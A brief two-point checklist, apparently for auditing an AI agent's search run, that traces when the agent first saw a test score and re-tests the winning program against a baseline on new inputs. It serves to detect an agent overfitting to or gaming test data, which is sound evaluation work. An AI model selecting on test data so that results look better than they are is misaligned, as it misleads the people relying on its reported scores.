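- Find the first time the agent saw a test score, and treat every later choice as selection on the test data.
- Read the winning program, then run it and the baseline on new inputs.
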